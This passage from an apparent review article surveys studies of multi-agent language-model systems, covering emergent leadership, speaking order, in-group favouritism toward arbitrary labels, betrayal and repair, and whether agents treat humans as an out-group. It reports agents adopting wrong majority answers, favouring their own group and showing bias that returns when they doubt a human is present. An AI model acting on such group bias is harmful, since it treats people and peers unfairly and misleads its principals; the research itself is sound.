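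Agents could also abstain. In one comparison, each protocol had 60 cases in which an agent contributed nothing. Under Sequential, the agent chose this itself in 38 cases, while under Coordinator the central agent had excluded it in all 60. Claude agents abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%. In groups of 256, about 45% of agents were idle. Dochkina interprets abstention as a sign that agents can judge their own competence. But an agent that acts late may abstain because the job is already done, and this is the better explanation if abstentions cluster at the end of the order.

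The groups stayed fairly flat. Dochkina measures hierarchy by the longest chain of agents in which each depends on the one before. The chain's length grew from 1 with four agents to 2 with 64, which the paper describes as at most two layers of management. In another set of experiments, it stayed at 1 for every group size. But an agent can depend on another without being under its authority, as a tester depends on programmers' code without taking orders from them. A more useful test for leadership was to remove the best-connected agent from a group of 32. Quality recovered within one round, so no agent had become indispensable, at least for tasks of this kind.

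### Why the speaking order matters

Despite the paper's title, the best protocol keeps one thing fixed, the order in which agents act. A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a task needs eight different roles, and eight agents each pick one at random at the same moment. The expected number of roles filled is

8 × (1 − (7/8)⁸) = 5.25,

so almost three go unfilled while others have two or more agents. Copies of the same model with the same information would probably choose even more alike. If the agents act in turn, each can see what is missing, and eight agents can fill all eight roles.

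The 14% advantage over central coordination may come from reading finished work and have little to do with freedom from a superior. Under central coordination, the coordinator plans once, before any work exists, and the other agents then work in parallel without seeing each other's results. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having a coordinator assign roles to agents that then work in sequence.

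Dochkina comes closest to testing the effect of freedom alone, by comparing eight agents with free or fixed roles. Claude did 3.5% better with free roles, and GLM-5 did 9.6% worse. Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organising themselves. Two models are weak evidence for such a strength threshold, but the results are a reason not to drop assigned roles everywhere.

A fixed order also creates a ranking among the agents. With 16 agents, the first one's work appears in the prompts of the other fifteen, while it reads none of theirs. This gives it strong control over the agenda, although no prompt calls it the leader. The last agent influences none of the others, but it can correct their work with no later agent to object. Dochkina does not report how influence varied with position. Rotating the order from task to task would show whether early agents lead because of their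 position or the content of their work.

### Different models in one group

Copies of one model differ only in their prompts and histories. Agents built on different models also have different habits from training, and some may take charge more readily. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven different models into a group chat to plan a project, usually a food delivery app. The system prompt gave each agent a neutral name and listed the others, with no roles or instructions about behaviour. Two language models coded 13,786 messages from 208 runs for five behaviours: leading, agreeing, small talk, technical detail and talk about the discussion itself.

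Each agent's profile is the share of its messages that show each behaviour. El Kandoussi compares profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two agents show the behaviours in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. For example, an agent that leads in 40% of its messages and agrees in 10% has a similarity of 0.47 with one that leads in 10% and agrees in 40%.

| Group | Mean similarity |
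|---|---|
| Seven different models | 0.56 |
| The same, with real model names | 0.77 |
| The same, without the list of other agents | 0.56 |
| The same, without the agent's own name | 0.68 |
| The same, with an empty system prompt | 0.89 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 |

The mixed groups were clearly more varied than the groups of identical agents, though copies of a different model might have been less uniform than the Llama copies were. An empty prompt removed the variety. Dropping only the list of other agents had no effect, and the rise in variety after dropping the agent's own name could be chance.

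When agents worked alone, only 4.2% of messages showed any of the five behaviours, compared with 64.3% in groups. El Kandoussi concludes that the profiles come from interaction, not the models' defaults, but this comparison can't show that because an agent on its own has nobody to greet, agree with or lead. The contrast between mixed groups and groups of identical agents suggests instead that each model has its own way of behaving, which appears only in groups. Showing every model the same recorded conversation and asking for the next message would test this.

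Models differed in their attempts to lead, among other behaviours, but El Kandoussi did not measure whether other agents followed. When one agent makes most of the suggestions, the agents have different habits, but they form a ranking only if the others act on those suggestions.

With real model names, leading and agreeing both became rarer, technical talk increased, and no model came to dominate. A ranking could have formed, since the names "GPT-OSS 120B" and "GPT-OSS 20B" include the models' sizes. The result doesn't support Barkett's suggestion that models defer to more capable partners, although the study wasn't designed to measure deference.

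The groups also had an eighth agent that sent only error messages because the host had withdrawn its model. Its absence gave another agent the chance to become a leader, but the agents seldom took it. In the 21 baseline runs, they responded to the absence 13 times. They only mentioned it in eight cases, took over the missing agent's work in two and redistributed its tasks in three.

### A sovereign written into the rules

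An older experiment produced a much steeper hierarchy. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) placed nine GPT-3.5 agents in a world where each needed food every day and could farm, trade, rob or donate. An agent facing a robber could resist or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its superior and could take its goods at will, but was expected to protect it from others.

All four baseline runs ended with every agent under a single sovereign. Over 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39.1% of actions before that point to 3.7% afterwards, while farming and trade increased. Dai and colleagues compare this with Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to an absolute ruler.

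The rules largely explain why a single sovereign emerged. A concession was permanent, and a subordinate could not refuse its superior. If a superior later conceded to another agent, all its subordinates went with it. Nine agents started out independent. Each time one of them conceded to another, the number of independent agents fell by one and could not rise again, so after eight such concessions only the sovereign remained. The agents could decide when to concede, but two rival leaders could coexist permanently only if neither ever conceded.

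Their decisions affected how quickly a sovereign emerged. In one baseline run, this happened on day 21. When agents remembered only the previous day, they forgot the earlier defeats that would have made conceding look sensible. A sovereign then took more than 90 days to emerge on average, and some groups apparently never produced one.

The sovereign need not have been much stronger than the rest. An agent's probability of winning a fight was

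P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − r)),

where s and r are the two fighters' strengths. Strengths typically differed from the average by about 0.2, and an advantage of 0.2 wins only 55% of fights. A few lucky victories could make an ordinary agent look unbeatable in its neighbours' memories, and the first concession would then fix that impression in the software. This is closer to an enforced permission than to the influence that Mason and Jonas had, which the other agents could withdraw at any time by writing to someone else.

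### How early attention compounds

Early luck can create a leader even without fights or permanent contracts. A message that gets a reply appears in more prompts, both in its original form and quoted or paraphrased in the reply, so other agents have more chances to answer it too. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage.

Suppose the five agents in the software team are equally good, and each new reply goes to one of them with a probability proportional to one plus the number of replies it has already received. Each agent has a 20% chance of getting the first reply. Whoever gets it has a 2/6, or 33%, chance of getting the next. An agent that gets the first two has a 3/7, or 43%, chance of getting the third, and one that gets the first three has a 4/8, or 50%, chance of getting the fourth. The chance that the same agent gets the first three replies is 2/6 × 3/7 = 1/7.

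Under this rule, an agent's expected share of later replies stays at whatever its current chance is. The agent with three early replies can expect about 50 of the next 100, and each of its colleagues 12 or 13. Over many teams and a long conversation, the most-answered agent receives on average

(1/5) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 46%

of the replies, and the least-answered one 4%. An observer who saw only the final counts would probably conclude that the team had recognised its best member.

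Stronger feedback makes the outcome more extreme. If the probability is proportional to the square of the same number, the agent with three early replies has a weight of 16, and the other agents have a combined weight of 4. That agent therefore has an 80% chance of getting the next reply. In the long run, one agent receives nearly all the replies.

The café does not fit this simple rule. Eleanor and Ava exchanged the most messages in the first 25 steps, which should have helped them keep their lead through cumulative advantage, but they lost it. One reason may be that a harness usually gives an agent only recent messages and a selection of memories. If replies depend only on the last few exchanges, an early lead fades once the early exchanges leave the prompt, and a chance run of replies can put another agent in the lead.

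An experimenter could test the rule by choosing an agent at random in each run and having the harness deliver three extra neutral replies to its first message. The chosen agents would be no better than the others on average. If they still attracted more replies fifty steps later, early attention alone would explain their higher rank.

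## Why agents favour their own group

A group label can raise an agent's standing among its peers, as can a title, a good proposal or early luck, even when the label carries no information about the agent. Tajfel's experiments showed this for people, and *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in language models. The study had 77 models complete sentence openings such as "We are", and the completions showed bias towards the in-group and against other groups, much like people's. Later studies attached the labels to agents, because completing a sentence is very different from deciding how to treat another agent.

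*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether a group label affects whom a model believes. A model sees seven other participants give the same wrong answer to a question with one correct answer. Without group labels, the 12 open-weight models gave up their own judgement for the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials on average. When the prompt placed the model in Group Blue and all seven peers were also Blue, the rate was 16.4%. When all seven were Green, it fell to 4.2%, although the colours meant nothing. Asking the models to reason before answering weakened the effect, with rates of 6.7% without labels, 8.0% for a Blue majority and 4.8% for a Green one.

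Ignoring the Green majority helped only because that majority was wrong. A model that discounts outsiders may also ignore them when they are right, and an outsider's correct answer may even make the model more likely to adopt its own group's wrong one. In another part of the study, Soffer and colleagues added one dissenter who gave the correct answer. Models adopted the wrong answer of an in-group majority in 16.7% of trials without a dissenter, 16.4% with a dissenter from the same group, and 21.4% with one from the other group, averaged over three kinds of group (colours, AI or human, and model families). In the software team, a Gold tester who correctly objects to a mistake by Blue programmers might make a Blue manager more likely to repeat it. One possible reason is that mixed labels draw attention to the division, but the experiment did not test this.

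Other studies use less arbitrary groups. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) gives an agent one peer with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the names of model families, which many systems already show to their agents. An agent could have a sensible reason to trust a similar persona or its own model family, so meaningless labels better isolate the effect of group membership.

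### Switching the labels on and off

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, followed labelled agents over longer runs. Twenty agents, half called Kappa and half Tilon, interacted for 500 turns. In each turn, the software picked an agent and a partner at random, and the agent chose one of six actions, such as a compliment, cooperation, criticism or a neutral acknowledgement. Each agent had a trust score between 0 and 1 for every peer, starting at 0.5. A compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, while a neutral acknowledgement left it unchanged. Lee tested six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and ran each condition 20 times.

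When Lee hid the partners' labels, agents ended up trusting both groups almost equally, with a difference below 0.008 for every model. When the labels were visible, agents ended up trusting their own group more, by an average of 0.014 (OLMo) to 0.100 (Qwen3). In one run, a Qwen3 agent trusted two partners equally, with a score of 0.50 for each. It greeted the one from the other group neutrally and, on the next turn, complimented the one from its own group. Labels also appeared next to every name in the agent's list of trust scores, but removing them from that list left 34–80% of the effect.

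When the agents could see the labels, they gave insiders a larger share of the compliments and outsiders a larger share of the neutral acknowledgements, but they did not criticise or gossip more. An auditor who counted only how often each action occurred would miss this bias.

The trust gap between insiders and outsiders is consistent with these small differences simply adding up, although Lee argues that they compound into structural inequality. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so in 500 turns each pair meets about 2.6 times. A Qwen3 agent's action raised trust by 0.054 more, on average, if the partner was an insider. Over 2.6 meetings this adds up to a gap of about 0.14, which is more than the 0.10 Lee observed. The gaps for the other five models were also smaller than this method predicts, probably because trust cannot rise above 1. Lee expects the gap to keep growing in longer runs, but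 that ceiling makes this doubtful. If agents rarely choose actions that lower trust, nearly every score will eventually approach 1 and the gap will close.

Lee's agents saw the labels while they were building up their histories. The experiment therefore shows that visible labels lead to bias, but not how much of the bias comes from the labels and how much from the agents' later experiences.

### Separating the label from the history

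Chen's experiment can separate the two. Each society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, which the software reassigns for every society. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and the agents involved see a record of the result. Every agent then makes a series of separate choices between two candidates, with the history and the group labels each shown or hidden. Agents don't remember their other test choices, so one choice can't influence the next. The study covers about 4,400 societies, fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

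If F stands for in-group favouritism, the two quantities of interest are

cue effect = F(label, no history) − F(no label, no history),

history effect = F(label, history) − F(label, no history).

Chen measured both in two versions of the task. In the free version, the agent divides ten points between the candidates and is told that it receives nothing, whatever the split. In the stake version, it can keep some or all of the points.

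When GPT-4.1-mini can't keep the points for itself, the cue effect is 6.23 points, enough to turn an even split into about eight points for the insider and two for the outsider. Ten rounds of history add 0.42 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. When the agent can keep the points, the cue effect falls to 1.84 and the history effect rises to 3.77.

The combined effect of the label and the history is 6.65 points when giving is free and 5.61 when the agent could keep the points, a smaller gap than for either effect alone. So agents with a label and a full history behave fairly similarly in the two versions, and the main difference is in how they behave before they have a history. The label alone accounts for nearly all of the favouritism when giving is free, but only about a third when the agent could keep the points. The table gives the same measures for ten of the eighteen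 models.

| Model | Cue effect, free | History effect, free | Cue effect, stake | History effect, stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.80 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
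| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

In the stake version, the history effect was reliably positive on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models and reached about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of them. The effect grew with the number of rounds. It reached its maximum after two rounds on GPT-5.6-terra and was still rising after ten on GPT-4.1 and o3.

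### How far to trust these numbers

Because the eight agents in a society share a history, Chen averages their answers into one value per society, and each comparison rests on four to eight values. That is enough to establish a four-point effect that appears in nearly every society, but it is weak evidence for small differences between models.

The wording of the prompt matters more. Chen tested four wordings, and one in plain prose reduced GPT-4.1-mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10 and GPT-4o's from 2.45 to 0.58. On the nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points under every wording, and Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for those models. The study is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

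The free task is especially sensitive to wording. Deleting the sentence that tells the agent it will receive nothing reduced GPT-4.1-mini's share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to 25%. Adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero. Chen concludes that a free choice encourages the model to act out its group membership, and that having to give up points largely stops this. But the new option also gives the points a third place to go. A version in which points the agent did not give away disappeared would show which change matters. The sacrifice is also only nominal, since the agents have no use for points, and dividing 100 coins instead of 4 did not change the proportions.

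A history also makes agents more generous, which can raise favouritism even if they divide what they give in the same proportions. Agents without a history keep between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model, while nearly all models keep less than 3 when given one. Suppose a GPT-4.1-mini agent without a history keeps 4 points and gives 3.9 to the insider and 2.1 to the outsider. If it gave away all ten in the same proportions, its favouritism would rise from 1.8 to 3.0. Generosity alone could account for perhaps a third of this model's history effect. But it cannot explain a change in the direction of favouritism, which Chen produced by writing the histories.

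### What the agents follow

In the scripted experiments, agents receive a false record of ten rounds. In a self-favouring history, each group gives more to its own members. In an even history, everyone splits the points five and five, and in a reversed history, the agent's own group favours the other one. In another script, both groups favour themselves, but the insider the agent must now judge has always given it between 0 and 2 points, while the outsider has given it 8 to 10. Two other scripts show only part of the self-favouring history, either the agent's own past choices or everyone else's.

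The table shows favouritism in the stake task with the labels hidden. Negative numbers mean that the outsider received more.

| Model | Even | Self-favouring | Reversed | Others' past only | Own past only | Record against group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.15 | 5.97 | −5.04 | 4.21 | 5.07 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 6.42 | −6.44 | 5.84 | 5.36 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.24 | 8.96 | −9.01 | 8.43 | 6.33 | −8.85 |
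| GPT-6 Astra | 0.02 | 5.61 | −6.72 | 4.96 | 0.23 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.85 | 7.21 | −5.44 | 6.52 | 5.23 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.03 | 5.74 | −5.91 | 3.63 | 1.61 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.83 | −3.23 | 0.65 | −0.28 | −4.02 |

All fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group after the reversed history and were close to neutral after the even one. Chen concludes that the agents have no fixed loyalty to their group and follow the norm they observe. When the individual's record conflicted with the group's, the eleven stronger OpenAI models followed the individual's record, and the four smallest followed the group's. Showing the labels in this test moved some mid-sized models back towards their own group, with GPT-4.1 going from −1.6 to +0.5.

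Reciprocity could explain much of this without any group norm. Insiders were generous to the agent in the self-favouring history, but in the reversed one they gave their points to the other side, so the agent has a personal reason to give them little. On GPT-5.6-terra, a reversed group history and a reversed individual record have almost the same effect (−9.01 and −8.85), which would be expected if the model mainly repays generous individuals.

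The scripts that show only the agent's own past are better evidence that repayment is not the only cause. They contain no gifts to repay, yet thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models still favoured the insider by 4.5 to 8.2 points. A group norm and consistency with their own earlier behaviour would explain this result equally well. The history effect probably combines repayment, consistency and imitation of others, in proportions that differ between models.

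Past interactions can also lead agents to treat groups differently, even if nobody in those interactions favoured a group. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, models allocated tasks to members of artificial groups that did not differ. The models still developed biases about the groups, and their allocations were more stratified than those of human participants. The paper links this to a trade-off between trying new options and repeating what has worked. If the first Gold agent succeeds at a task and the first Blue agent fails, a model that keeps choosing Gold may never discover that the groups are equally good.

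### Recognising a name or a group

After a real or scripted history, agents often favour insiders even when the labels are hidden. The record still contains names, so an agent may be looking up how "A3" behaved rather than showing a lasting attachment to the group. Chen tested this by giving the same two candidates new names. This reduced favouritism to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models when labels were hidden, but made little difference when they were visible.

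An agent needs a name or a label to connect a candidate with past interactions. A name identifies one individual's record, though the agent may also use it to look up that individual's group. A label lets the agent apply its experience with a group to members it has never met. GPT-4.1-mini's favouritism between two labelled newcomers was 3.49 points higher when the model had a history than when it had none, although neither newcomer had played with anyone.

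Chen's and Lee's studies agree on this point, although Chen presents the renaming test as a correction to Lee. Lee found no bias when the labels were hidden from the start. The agents then had no reason to treat the groups differently, so no history of favouritism could develop.

This also limits the claim that history matters more than the label. In the live societies, the agents created the history themselves, and in the first round the labels were their only reason to prefer one group. A label may therefore have a small direct effect and still cause the pattern the agents later follow.

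### Why some models look neutral

GPT-6 Astra's behaviour depended heavily on the opening moves. In the societies where it played live, it split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies and barely responded to labels or history, so a tester would probably call it unbiased. But when Chen gave it a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points.

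The live societies contained only copies of Astra. Each copy began by splitting evenly, so every copy saw an even history and kept splitting evenly. Astra responded much more to others' behaviour than to its own, showing 5.0 points of favouritism when it saw only their choices and 0.2 when it saw only its own. It might well start to favour its own group if placed among agents that do so, but Chen did not run a live society of that kind. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly.

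Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly in live societies, but scripted histories swayed it more towards the other group than towards its own. It favoured the other group by 3.2 points when its own group had done so, and it repaid a generous outsider. When each group had favoured itself, it favoured its own by only 0.8 points. Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. A preference for generosity towards outsiders would produce the same result, and eight societies per test are too few to say much about the cause.

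### Betrayal and repair

Groups that have formed can also break apart. After ten real rounds, Chen added scripted events to each agent's history. In one version, two named members of the agent's own group persecuted it for five rounds while the other members went along. Agents rated how strongly they identified with each group from 1 to 7, and Chen subtracted the out-group rating from the in-group rating. The difference fell by 3 to 9 points and became negative on all fifteen OpenAI models, meaning the agents now identified more with the out-group than with their own group.

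Agents on 12 of the 15 models also gave much less to members of their group who had not taken part. Of the points they withheld, they kept eight or nine out of ten and seldom gave any to the other group. Only the smallest models continued giving to a group they said they wanted to leave.

Chen also let agents give up three of their ten points to leave their group. Without persecution, no agents left on 13 of the models. After their own group betrayed them, 92–100% left on 14 of the models. When the other group was the persecutor and a neutral third group existed, agents' questionnaire answers were a poor guide to whether they would leave. None of the GPT-4.1 and Astra agents said they would leave, but all of them did. Most agents that left joined the neutral group.

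In a separate test of repair, the two persecutors apologised, returned the points or were publicly reprimanded by the rest of the group. In a comparison condition, nothing happened. Fourteen rounds later, GPT-5.6-terra agents favoured their group by 2.3 points with no repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned and 9.3 after a reprimand. The reprimand restored identification with the group most effectively on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. It did not restore relations with the persecutors, and victims on the strong models still gave them almost nothing.

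Chen interprets the reprimand as a signal of the group's norm, which the agent then follows. A more ordinary explanation is that the agent also had a grievance against the other members, because they had gone along with the persecution. A reprimand deals with that grievance, while an apology from two persecutors doesn't show what the others think. The experimenter could separate the explanations by keeping the other members unaware of the persecution until it was over. If a reprimand still worked better than an apology, the norm explanation would be more convincing. The evidence is also less tightly controlled than in the earlier tests, because each kind of repair was tested on a different set of six societies.

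### One member's disgrace

A group's response also influences how its members treat a cheat. When an uninvolved member of the group cheated in a tournament, agents on 14 of the 15 models gave it almost no points, and 96–100% of them gave up a point to disavow it, but they treated the rest of the group much as before. If the other members publicly condemned the cheat, fewer agents gave up a point to add their own disavowal. On GPT-4.1, the share fell from 100% to 67%. If the group excused the cheat, the share fell to 44% on GPT-4.1 and to 8% on o3. In a company's team, a few messages that excuse a colleague's rule-breaking might be enough to stop other agents from objecting.

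Chen also expected agents to treat the whole group better if a tournament winner shared the prize. They did not, except possibly with the two smallest models, although a winner who had cheated received more if it shared. Chen suggests that a single act changes an individual's reputation, whereas agents infer a group norm from repeated behaviour. This is reasonable, but Chen proposed it after the prediction failed, so it needs a separate test.

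### Why agents decline richer groups

In another experiment, Chen gave three groups of four agents unequal wealth. Members of the richest group began with 100 to 110 points, those of the middle group with 50 to 60, and those of the poorest with 0 to 10. After ten rounds, every agent could move to another group for free and keep its wealth. Almost no members of low-status groups left, although social identity theory predicts that they will when they can. Across 2,304 offers, no agent accepted on eight of the fifteen OpenAI models, and at most 10% accepted on six others. Agents that stayed typically explained that their own group had returned their support.

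Staying also made financial sense. An agent that moved would keep its own wealth, gain none of its new group's, and arrive without a record. On the stronger models, agents choosing between an established member of their group and a newcomer gave the established member about nine points and the newcomer about one. A poor agent that was receiving generous gifts from its colleagues could expect to lose those gifts if it joined the rich group. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of loyalty, though they do show that the word "rich" is not enough to attract these agents.

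An invitation from the richest other group was more effective on some models. All of the GPT-4o-mini agents accepted, as did 93% of those on GPT-4o and about half on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1. The acceptance rate was at most 3% on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-terra, o3 and three other models, and at most 2% on the Claude models. Chen suggests that agents respond to being wanted unless their own group already treats them well. The models that accepted more often may also just be more inclined to do what a message asks. Having the agent's current group send an equally friendly invitation to stay at the same time would help to distinguish these explanations.

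On 14 of the 15 models, agents that moved to a new group quickly began to favour strangers with its label over strangers with their old group's label. Agents on some models, including o3 and Astra, still rewarded familiar members of their old group who had been generous to them. GPT-5.6-terra agents switched completely to favouring the new group, though most still said they preferred their old one.

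### From biased agents to a divided population

Chen's agents shared out points but did not discuss anything. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled what could happen when biased agents exchange opinions. Each of 100 simulated agents has a yes-or-no opinion on a set of issues and a level of trust in every other agent. A listener's trust in the speaker rises when it agrees with a message and falls when it disagrees.

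The model represents agreement by a number h, which is positive when the listener agrees with a message. A biased listener adds b to h if the speaker has the same label and subtracts b if the speaker has the other one. If h = −0.5 and b = 1, the listener mildly disagrees with the message, but the adjusted value is +0.5 for an insider and −1.5 for an outsider. The same message therefore makes the listener trust an insider more and an outsider less.

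The outcome depends on how strong the bias is and how many agents have it. A population can split into camps unrelated to the labels, or into camps that match the labels in both opinion and trust. With a very strong bias, trust follows the label whatever the agents' opinions. If the bias favours outsiders instead, the population may never settle into two camps. Testing one agent can reveal its bias, but not which of these outcomes will follow.

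Caticha and colleagues tested their updating rule against a real language model. The rule predicted the direction of 94.7% of 550 changes in opinion and 86.0% of 712 changes in trust. But those tests did not include group labels, and the simulated populations did not contain language models. The simulation also gives each biased agent a fixed bias, whereas the agents in Chen's study changed their behaviour depending on the history. If a few even-handed agents can make even-handedness the norm early on, real populations may be easier to keep together than the simulation suggests.

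### When the outsiders are human

A group boundary between AI agents and people would be more worrying than one between Blue and Gold. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests for such a boundary with a design close to Tajfel's. Sixty-four GPT-4o-mini agents each play a middle-school student and allocate points to two recipients by picking one of 13 columns in a table. In one table, column 7 gives both recipients 12 points, column 4 gives the first 15 and the second 9, and column 1 gives them 18 and 6. The agent that chooses receives nothing.

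In the all-agent condition, the 64 agents form two groups. In the human condition, they form one group, and the prompt tells them that everyone in the other group is human. The researchers used three tables, in which the second recipient loses roughly twice as much as the first gains, the same amount, or roughly half as much. The results below are the average column numbers the agents chose. When the recipients come from different groups, the first is always from the chooser's own group, so a lower number means more favouritism.

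| Cost to the second recipient | Two insiders | Insider and outside agent | Insider and human outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| About double the gain | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal to the gain | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half the gain | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

Agents clearly favoured insiders over outsiders, especially when the outsiders lost relatively little as a result. The difference grew over repeated trials. When the researchers swapped the recipients' rows in the equal-cost table, the choices moved to the other end, so the agents were not simply picking low column numbers.

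The favouritism disappeared when the other group was labelled human. Despite the paper's title, the agents did not treat people worse in the ordinary version of the experiment. Wang and colleagues propose that models have learned a norm of fairness towards humans, which applies only when they believe a human is present. When the researchers made the agents doubt that a human was present, the bias returned, even though the other group was still labelled human.

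That result supports the role of belief, but it is not clear that the boundary in the experiment separates AIs from humans. The prompts describe each agent as a schoolchild with a name, an age and interests, so an agent playing this part may not see itself as an AI among AIs. The study also tested just one small model, and agents lost nothing by giving, which is when Chen found that labels have their largest effect.

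Soffer and colleagues avoided the role-playing problem by telling models truthfully that they were AI assistants. The models were persuaded by a unanimous wrong answer in 17.4% of trials when it came from other AI assistants, 11.8% when it came from humans, and 13.3% when it came from participants without labels. The last two rates did not differ reliably, so the models gave extra weight to other AIs without clearly discounting people. Soffer and colleagues suggest this may be because training rewards deference to humans, or because the models assumed the unlabelled participants were human. If the models did assume this, comparing the human and unlabelled conditions cannot show whether they discount people.

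Researchers could also use Chen's stake task to test whether a norm of fairness towards humans holds when agents must give up points to be fair, and whether it still holds after they see other agents ignore it. One group would consist of AI agents that know they are AIs and the other of people, and each agent could keep the points for itself. Scripted histories would show the people as having been generous, even-handed or stingy.

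## How groups form when none are assigned

Prompts assigned Chen's agents to groups, and software formed the communities in Ji and colleagues' village. Other experiments assign no groups, and researchers look for them based on where the agents stand, which words they share, or how they act when a resource is scarce. They usually find clusters, but it is much harder to show that the members of a cluster treat one another as a group.

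### Who can hear whom

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten copies of a small Llama 2 model at random on a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. The agents started with no personalities, memories or task. At each of 100 steps, every agent sent a message to all agents up to five squares away in each direction. It also summarised its situation as a new memory and either moved one square or stayed.

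This rule produces clusters by itself. An agent's hearing range covers 121 of the 2,500 squares, so two agents placed at random can hear each other about 5% of the time. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so about two pairs should be within hearing range before anyone moves. The agents also mostly moved up or to the right, so neighbours tended to drift in the same direction.

Conversation probably strengthened the clusters. Takata and colleagues varied the hearing range from 0 to 25 squares, with ten runs for each range. Agents often chose to stay where they were when they could exchange messages, but rarely when they could hear nobody. An agent that stops to talk remains within range of its neighbour, whose next message gives it another reason to stay. At very wide ranges, agents stayed less often, perhaps because they could keep talking while they moved.

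The researchers identified clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points within a chosen distance of each other. They set that distance to the hearing range, so a cluster is a set of agents linked by who can hear whom. The runs with no messages are a useful comparison, but the study has no null model in which agents drift in the same directions at random. It therefore can't show whether the clusters were larger or lasted longer than expected by chance.

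### Shared words

Words spread inside these clusters. In one run, an agent used the hashtags "#agent0", "#cooperation" and "#competition" at step 1. A neighbour adopted them, and so did a third agent that joined the cluster later. The agents also invented details about the empty grid. One cluster talked about a cave and a hill, another about treasure and trees. By step 100, the first agent's memory described an alliance of ten agents searching for hidden treasure under a rotating leadership.

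The words could hardly have spread any other way, because agents could communicate only through messages, which reached only those within range. The alliance in the first agent's memory also included all ten agents, so it had no outsiders.

Individual agents did become less alike on a Myers-Briggs personality test that Takata and colleagues gave them before and after the run. Nine of the ten started with the same type, and they finished with five types among them. However, scores on three of the test's four scales started near the midpoint, so a few changed answers could produce a new type. The types also didn't follow the clusters, since the two agents that shared hashtags from the first step ended up with different types.

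The El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, concerns people who each want to visit a bar, but only if it isn't crowded. In a later study, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put 20 GPT-4o agents on a similar grid with a 10-by-10 bar in the middle. The prompt set no goal. The bar counted as crowded when it held at least 12 agents, and only agents inside learned whether it was crowded or comfortable. Agents could hear each other within five squares if both were inside the bar or both were outside it.

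In ten runs of 1,000 steps, most agents went to the bar, and they consistently gathered before it filled up. The researchers counted a gathering once more than 60% of agents were within ten squares of their group's average position. A full bar nearly meets that definition, so the gathering could hardly come much later than the crowd. Better evidence comes from replacing the word "bar" with "library" and changing nothing else, which cut the delay between gathering and crowding to around zero. The early gathering therefore probably came from what the model had learned about bars, where people meet up before going in.

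Agents outside the bar also stayed put 81.2% of the time when it was crowded, compared with 39.0% when it was not. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for space, but the agents outside received no report on crowding and couldn't hear anyone inside. They may have heard about it from agents that had left, or the agents still outside once the bar filled may have been those that had already settled there.

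Hashtags appeared in this study too, but they did not mark separate groups. In one run, "#collaboration" and "#positivity" started in one cluster after step 900 and soon spread to the others. Across the ten runs, agents left the bar less often around the time the first hashtag appeared. Takata and colleagues argue that hashtags played a critical role in this decline, but acknowledge that it began several steps earlier. Adding a hashtag to a randomly chosen agent's messages would show whether the hashtag affects who stays.

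### Similar responses to scarcity

Agents can also behave alike without communicating. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reduces the El Farol problem to a repeated choice. In each round, N agents separately decide whether to request one unit of a resource with capacity C. If there are at most C requests, each agent that made one gains a point and each agent that held back loses one. If there are more than C, the system overloads and the scores reverse.

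Suppose seven agents share a capacity of 4 and five of them request a unit. The system overloads, the five lose a point each, and the two that held back gain one. If one of the five had held back, the four remaining requests would have succeeded. When each agent requests with probability one half, independently of the others, the chance of overload is

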